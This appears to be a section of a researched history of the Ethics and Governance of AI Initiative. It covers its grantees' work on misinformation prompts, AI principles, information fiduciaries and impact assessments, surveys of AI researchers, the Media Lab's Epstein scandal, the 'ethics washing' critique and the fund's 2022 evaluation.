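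If so, a reminder about accuracy should help. In two further experiments with about 1,500 people in total, some participants rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline before deciding what to share. In one experiment, the gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines was 2.0 times as large as in the comparison group. In the other, it was 2.4 times as large.

The team then tried this on Twitter with 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers considered unreliable. They sent each user a private message asking how accurate they thought one non-political headline was. The messages went out on randomly chosen days, so the researchers could compare people who had just received one with people who hadn't yet. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sites that users linked to, as rated by fact-checkers, rose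 by about 5%. The experiment couldn't show whether the effect lasted or whether the articles users linked to were true.

Later tests mostly found smaller effects. In 2021 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment by Pennycook's team on COVID-19 headlines. They found no effect among their first 701 participants, and a small one after increasing the sample to 1,583. In 2022 Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 of their own group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10%. In 2024 a team including both men reported on a trial that showed prompts as advertisements to 33 million Facebook users. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, the advertisements reduced the chance of doing so again by 2.6%. Prompts cost little to run, so even this reduction could be worthwhile on a large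 platform, but most sharing of misinformation would continue.

CivilServant, which also received $275,000, ran experiments with online communities. Its founder, J. Nathan Matias, had begun the work at the Media Lab. He started its best-known trial in 2016, before the Initiative existed. Software posted the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions in Reddit's science forum. Matias reported in 2019 that, across 2,190 discussions, posting the rules raised newcomers' likelihood of complying by more than 8 percentage points. It also increased their participation by 70% on average, although moderators had reason to worry that a list of rules would put newcomers off. The trial covered only one heavily moderated forum, and the moderators who decided which comments broke the rules could see when the rules were posted.

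There is much less evidence of what companies did with these findings. CivilServant said that Disqus, which runs comment sections for other websites, had added features and sent advice on preventing harassment to hundreds of thousands of sites. Etulain and colleagues cite only a Media Lab progress report for this claim. Pennycook told them that the Regina team was testing prompts with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and had advised TikTok on an experiment but never learned the result. Companies rarely tell outside researchers whether they have used their advice, and some require secrecy, so the grantees may have had more influence than anyone can document or less than they believed.

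### Principles, duties and impact assessments

By 2019 companies, governments and campaigners had published dozens of statements of principle about AI. Jessica Fjeld, Nele Achten and colleagues at the Berkman Klein Center compared 36 of them in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2020. They sorted the principles into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. All 36 documents covered fairness, and all but one covered privacy and accountability, but only 25 covered human control. The more recent documents tended to cover all eight themes, which Fjeld and her colleagues saw as a sign that a common core was emerging. Organisations that agree on fairness as a principle can still disagree about what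 it requires, as the two sides in the COMPAS dispute did.

The Berkman Klein Center also advised an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The centre told the fund that its guidance had resulted in the OECD's principles on AI, which 42 countries adopted in May 2019. The centre's part in the principles is less certain than their adoption. Etulain and colleagues cite a report that the centre wrote in January 2019, but the expert group had more than 50 members. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* could not have shaped the OECD's text, because it came out later and compared that text with other documents.

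Zittrain and the Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that internet companies holding large amounts of personal data should become "information fiduciaries". Fiduciaries such as doctors and lawyers learn sensitive things about their clients and have a legal duty not to use that information against the clients' interests. The companies would have a similar duty of loyalty. A mapping service, for example, could still show advertisements, but it couldn't secretly send a driver the long way round because a restaurant had paid it to.

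Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Data Care Act in 2018 and again in 2021. It would have given online companies duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, but Congress did not pass it. The bill's link to Balkin and Zittrain's proposal is well documented, since Schatz had publicly cited Zittrain. But the two had set out the proposal in *The Atlantic* in October 2016, before the fund existed, so the Initiative can at most have paid for its later development.

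In 2019, the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen doubted that a company could be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, to whom its directors owe duties. A doctor doesn't usually profit from a patient's bad decisions, but a company that relies on targeted advertising earns more when users reveal more and stay online longer. Khan and Pozen also worried that the proposal would distract from stronger measures, such as limiting the companies' size or changing how they make money. Supporters can answer that a statute could put users' interests first, but its effect would depend heavily on how strictly regulators defined disloyalty.

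AI Now, which received $662,000, focused on government agencies. Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz and colleagues published its framework for algorithmic impact assessments in April 2018. Before using an automated system, an agency would tell the public about it, assess its likely effects on fairness and rights, and invite comments. Outside researchers could examine the system over time, and people affected by it could challenge the agency. The framework was modeled on environmental law, which often requires public bodies to study a project's effects before approving it.

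Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using a system and to publish the results. Officials answer a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels, and systems at higher levels face stricter requirements, such as expert review and a human decision-maker. The directive is close to the first part of AI Now's framework, but departments mostly assess themselves, and outside researchers don't get the continuing access that AI Now wanted.

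AI Now told the fund in August 2018 that the Canadian government, while drafting the directive, had proposed requiring assessments for all systems. The government confirms on its website that it uses them, but Etulain and colleagues quote no Canadian official on where the idea came from. The shared name and the timing make some influence likely. AI Now's claim is better supported than the one about the OECD because the Canadian rules contain a recognisable version of what the group had proposed.

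### The surveys of AI researchers

The Initiative came closest to addressing the longer-term risks that Gasser had treated as a lower priority when it gave $250,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The grant helped pay for a survey of machine learning researchers, which also received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI risk, and from a US Defense Department research programme.

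*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. The team wrote to 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) responded at least in part. Respondents were somewhat more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and 91% were men.

Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought AI safety should receive more priority than it did. The figure had been 47% in a similar survey in 2016, but the new questionnaire defined safety more broadly, so concern may have grown by less than 21 percentage points. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that research institutions should discuss possible harms before publishing. At the time, researchers were arguing about OpenAI's decision to release its text generator GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. Eighty-four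 per cent thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought the same of trained models.

The respondents and the American public trusted different institutions to develop AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56 in a 2018 survey. Researchers rated the United Nations at 1.74, against the public's 1.06, and the Partnership on AI at 1.89. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation began working on such weapons.

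Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) published the same survey's predictions in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They defined human-level machine intelligence as the point at which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. In the 289 combined forecasts, researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. But researchers asked when the probability would reach a given level predicted much earlier dates than those asked how probable it was by a given year.

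Expectations for particular tasks had changed more. Researchers now gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. They also expected AI to do well in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for university students, about 29 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had.

The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 2%, and of an extremely good one at 20%. They answered before ChatGPT was released. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 using a similar definition, the date for an even chance was earlier, at 2047.

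## The Media Lab scandal, the charge of ethics washing and the end of the fund, 2019 to 2022

The Initiative had 32 projects running in 2019, more than in any other year. It lost one of its leaders that September, when Joi Ito resigned as director of the Media Lab after weeks of reports about money he had accepted from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender.

Epstein had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution and procuring a person under 18 for prostitution. Federal agents arrested him in July 2019 on sex-trafficking charges, and he died in jail the next month. In mid-August Ito published an apology, disclosing that Epstein had given money to the Media Lab and invested in Ito's venture funds.

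Two researchers with ties to the Initiative then said they would leave the lab, as AP (2019) reported. Ethan Zuckerman directed the lab's Center for Civic Media, which had studied online political media with the Berkman Klein Center. Nathan Matias, the founder of CivilServant, was a visiting scholar. Zuckerman said his group's social justice work was hard to do "in a place that violated its own values so clearly", according to The Tech's *Two academics to leave Media Lab over Epstein ties* (2019).

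In early September Ronan Farrow reported in *The New Yorker* that the lab's ties to Epstein went much deeper, and that Ito had taken steps to keep Epstein's name out of official records. On 7 September Ito resigned as director of the lab and as a professor and employee of MIT, in a letter that WBUR obtained for *Director Of MIT Media Lab Resigns Over Financial Ties To Jeffrey Epstein* (2019). The Miami Herald reported that he also left the board of the Knight Foundation "effective immediately". Until then he had been a trustee of one of the fund's donors while heading its second-largest recipient.

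### Epstein's money and the Initiative

MIT's governing board hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate. *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) found ten gifts from Epstein totaling $850,000, nine of them made after his conviction.

| Purpose of the gifts | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky's research at the Media Lab | 2002 | $100,000 |
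| Seth Lloyd's research in engineering and physics | 2012, 2017 | $225,000 |
| Ito's discretionary use | 2013 | $100,000 |
| Joscha Bach's research at the Media Lab | 2013–2014 | $300,000 |
| Neri Oxman's research at the Media Lab | 2015, 2017 | $125,000 |
| Total | | $850,000 |

None of these gifts was for the Initiative. The only one that Ito could spend as he liked arrived in May 2013, more than three years before the donors announced the fund. Epstein also put $1.25 million into two of Ito's private ventures, but that money didn't go to MIT. The Miami Foundation held the Initiative's money, and the fund's published donor lists don't include Epstein.

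A list of donors wouldn't necessarily reveal a gift made through someone else. Ito had suggested that Epstein "swap donations with someone else's foundation", according to Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020). Epstein claimed to have arranged $2 million for the Media Lab from Bill Gates and $5 million from the investor Leon Black. Those claims probably explain why early reports gave much larger totals, such as the "more than $8 million" in Axios' *MIT Media Lab director resigns over financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein* (2019). Gates's representatives denied that Epstein had anything to do with Gates's gift, and Braceras and colleagues found no evidence that either man had passed on Epstein's money. They investigated gifts to MIT, not the Miami Foundation's accounts, but their findings include no sign of a swap involving the Initiative's donors.

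The closest connection is through Reid Hoffman, one of the fund's two largest donors. Hoffman got to know Epstein through Ito in 2013, while helping to raise money for the Media Lab, as Lazarus (2025) reported in *Fortune*. In September 2019 Hoffman apologised for having "helped to repair" Epstein's reputation by taking part in fundraising with him. In March 2017, two months after the fund's announcement, Epstein had emailed Hoffman to propose a huge charitable fund to replace programmes that President Trump wanted to cut. The email, one of those released in 2025, didn't mention AI, and the released emails don't show whether Hoffman replied.

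Hoffman has said his contact with Epstein was limited to fundraising. Justice Department documents released in 2026 suggest a longer and more personal relationship, according to Bloomberg Law's *How Jeffrey Epstein Used Reid Hoffman to Court Big Tech's Elite* (2026). Such a relationship would not be evidence that Epstein paid for any of the Initiative's work.

From 2013, three MIT vice-presidents who knew of Epstein's record approved his gifts to the lab, on condition that they stayed small and unpublicised. Braceras and colleagues concluded that accepting the money broke no policy, because MIT had none on controversial donors, but they called the decision a serious error of judgement. Ito (2026) still cites the vice-presidents' approval in his defence. But a member of his staff had warned him in March 2013 that Epstein "might not be an individual the Lab should work with", and the senior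 administrators never knew that Epstein was visiting the campus.

### Did the scandal end the fund?

If the donors had shut the Initiative down because of Ito, they would probably have had more money left to take back. Although Etulain and colleagues date no grant later than 2019, the fund had committed most of its money by then. It had raised about $26 million and awarded $23.3 million, or 90%, and the rest presumably had to cover staff and administration. Existing projects continued, one of them until 2022. The evaluators write that the Initiative was nearing the end of its funding when the Miami Foundation hired them in August 2021.

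The Media Lab may have lost a grant. The Berkman Klein Center received annual awards for 2017, 2018 and 2019, but the Media Lab received them only for the first two years. The Center signed its first agreement in September 2017 and filed its final report on the second year in September 2019. If the Media Lab was on the same calendar, its third award would have been due in the month Ito resigned. The donors may have withheld a third award or never planned one. Etulain and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they never mention Epstein.

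The scandal could also have discouraged the donors from refilling the fund. The Media Lab, one of the two centres they had chosen for its reputation, had lost its director, and a committee of five was running it, according to MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*. But the donors may have had other reasons. Tim Hwang, the Initiative's director, had wanted to pay for work that nobody else would support, and by 2019 companies and universities were spending far more on AI ethics than the fund ever had. MIT alone was opening a $1 billion college of computing focused on AI. The simplest explanation is that the Initiative spent what it had raised and nobody gave it more. How much the Epstein scandal contributed to the lack of new donations is unknown.

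### Ochigame's charge

The Initiative's reputation suffered further after Ito resigned. Rodrigo Ochigame had worked as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group for 14 months and quit immediately after the August apology. In December 2019, Ochigame published *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* in The Intercept. The essay begins with Epstein but is mostly about the technology industry. It argues that academic talk of "ethical AI", which Ito and the fund had done much to promote, served a corporate effort to avoid binding law.

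The accusation already had a name. In April 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger had accused companies of "ethics washing", meaning that they paid for ethical debate to create an illusion of action and hold off real regulation, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). Ochigame gave the idea a more exact form by distinguishing three ways in which governments can treat a technology:

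1. They pass no law, and companies follow ethical principles if they choose to.
2. They encourage or require technical adjustments that don't cost much profit, such as tests for bias.
3. They restrict the technology or ban it.

Ochigame argued that companies favour voluntary principles and technical adjustments because both let them keep selling the product. Large companies may even prefer a mild law to none, since they can afford compliance specialists and their smaller rivals can't. Microsoft, for example, was lobbying in Washington state for a law requiring bias tests for facial recognition, while Somerville and three Californian cities were banning the technology. On this view, research on making algorithms fairer can help the industry even when the researchers are sincere, because it implies that the product should be fixed rather than banned.

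Ochigame also described close personal and financial ties between the fund and the technology industry. Hwang had come from Google. Google, Facebook and Microsoft helped sponsor the fairness conference that the fund had supported. About $20 million of the fund's money came from two technology investors, Hoffman and Pierre Omidyar, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. Ito raised moral concerns with executives in a friendly way while asking them for donations or investments.

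### The dispute over California's bail bill

The essay's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, an industry-founded body that included the Media Lab. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on S.B. 10, the California bill that replaced cash bail and expanded the use of risk assessments. The bill required the state's Judicial Council to address bias in the scores, and the staff saw "room to impact this legislation".

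Ochigame and three colleagues objected in December. Their research had led them to oppose the scores altogether, but the draft listed "minimum requirements for responsible deployment", such as better data and training for users. One colleague complained that this would "validate" risk assessments by treating their faults as technical problems. Another thought that the ACLU and MIT were giving the Partnership credibility without having any power in it. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership, and one suggested giving the money to groups already working on criminal justice.

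Ito agreed with much of this. In a message to David Siegel, a hedge fund manager and member of MIT's governing body, he complained that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say" against unreliable algorithms such as bail scores. In January 2019 he and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how promoting AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", though both said they had started with better intentions. The Media Lab still stayed in the Partnership.

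The objections had some effect. In the final statement, the Partnership's staff noted that many experts thought it unjust to detain anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this a meek concession, and an easy one because none of the big member companies sold bail scores. The Partnership's April 2019 report was still fairly severe, and described its ten requirements for such tools as largely unfulfilled. California's voters rejected the bail law in a November 2020 referendum, so it never took effect.

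Ito's private complaint is the strongest part of Ochigame's case, since Ito was not hostile to the companies and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Access Now, a grantee of the fund, later reached a similar view. Etulain and colleagues report that it resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, writing that it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes. However, both complaints are about the Partnership, and the fund was a separate body with its own money.

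### What the fund's grants say about the charge

Some of the fund's grants are hard to explain if it existed to protect companies from restrictive law. It paid for the campaign to ban face surveillance in Massachusetts, the kind of regulation that Ochigame says companies oppose, and for the Electronic Frontier Foundation's court cases against secret software. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which applies statistics to human rights cases, received $300,000 and published research on pretrial risk assessments. The Media Lab's research against risk scores was also an Initiative project.

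Advocacy groups received about 5% of the money and universities 80%. University grants could also pay for work that companies disliked, so the 80% doesn't measure the industry's influence. Ochigame acknowledged that some of the research was "useful and nuanced" but said that most well-funded work in the field suited the industry's agenda. The essay doesn't count projects or grants to support this, and its examples come from the whole field, including programmes that Facebook and Amazon funded directly.

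Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as Ochigame disclosed, so one investor's money supported both the Initiative and the publication that attacked it. Omidyar's money evidently didn't prevent criticism in this case. Some applicants may have chosen safer subjects because they guessed what technology investors would like, but neither the essay nor the fund's records can show how many did.

Elettra Bietti, then a doctoral student at Harvard Law School, made a more general reply in a paper for the 2020 fairness conference. Bietti accepted that companies used the language of ethics to excuse weak self-regulation, but warned against the opposite mistake of dismissing moral philosophy because companies had misused the word "ethics". She called this "ethics bashing". Critics need moral reasoning to explain why self-regulation is inadequate or why a technology should be banned. Ochigame's objection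 to jailing people on the basis of a score is itself a moral argument. Bietti's reply doesn't refute the charge against the industry, but it is a reason not to treat every project with "ethics" in its title as part of a lobbying campaign.

Ochigame was probably right that companies gained from a debate about fixing their products, but the essay leaves out too much of the work the Initiative funded to be a good description of it.

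### The 2022 evaluation

Etulain and colleagues looked more broadly at the results. They interviewed 30 of the 37 people they approached and sent a survey to 37 of the 39 grantees, but only eight returned it. The Initiative had never written down how its grants were supposed to bring about change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct its reasoning and judge the projects against that.

Fourteen grantees gave examples of informing governments or companies. Ten linked their work to a change in policy or practice. Seven, which had received $1.37 million between them, reported nothing beyond their outputs, such as papers and prototypes. The grantees had produced more than 250 publications. In a random sample of 45 academic pieces, a third had at least 100 citations and almost a third had five or fewer.

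The evaluators thought the Initiative should have supported a wider range of organisations. Only six of the 39 grantees were based outside the United States. They found that nobody had made an official effort to bring the projects together and the Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab had not sustained their collaboration. Building a community had been one of the founders' main aims. Some interviewees said a community for AI ethics definitely existed and the two centres had helped to create it, but others thought computer scientists and social scientists had never really united. The evaluators blamed the Initiative's structure and incentives. The upheaval at the Media Lab probably made matters worse, but they don't discuss it.

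The counts of successful grantees are less reliable than they appear. Most of the evidence came from grantees' reports to their funders or from interviews with grantees. Only two of the 30 interviewees were outsiders. The evaluators say that most examples of informing policy were "offered or inferred, rather than explicitly measured", and they could not compare the results with what would have happened without the grants.

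For example, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, received $250,000 and supported two fellows. It listed Twitter's and Pinterest's bans on political advertising among the changes the fellows had contributed to, but admitted that direct attribution was difficult. Politicians, journalists and the companies' own employees had been arguing about such advertising for years. A fellow's work could have been important or made no difference, but the evaluators still had to count Mozilla as a success or not.

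The ten successes therefore range from Amazon's public acknowledgement of the Oxford fairness research to claims that nobody outside the grantee had confirmed. The count could also be too low, since some companies forbade grantees to discuss their advice and few grantees returned the survey. The figures are best read as a list of plausible cases to investigate, and they can't be used to calculate the fund's success rate.

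### What survived

Several organisations that the fund helped start had outgrown it by 2022. The Markup used its seed money to hire staff and look for other donors, and had raised $25 million by the end of the grant. It began publishing in 2020 and joined CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California, in 2024. DigiChina, which translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, started as a project at the New America Foundation with $250,000 from the fund. It moved to Stanford University and secured several years of support from the Ford Foundation.

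Other projects remained small. More than 30 researchers and journalists had asked to use Tattle's data and tools for checking rumours in India. The Data Nutrition Project was still working on its dataset labels with a part-time team. CivilServant had moved to Cornell University and become the Citizens and Technology Lab.

Etulain and colleagues found no sign that the two centres' joint courses on AI ethics were still running. The Berkman Klein Center had folded Assembly into a new Institute for Rebooting Social Media.

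Both centres have continued to work on AI separately. Zittrain turned to AI agents, programs that act online with little supervision, and argued in *The Atlantic* in 2024 that they needed labels and a way to be shut down. In 2025 the Media Lab launched a programme called Advancing Humans with AI to study how AI affects the people who use it.
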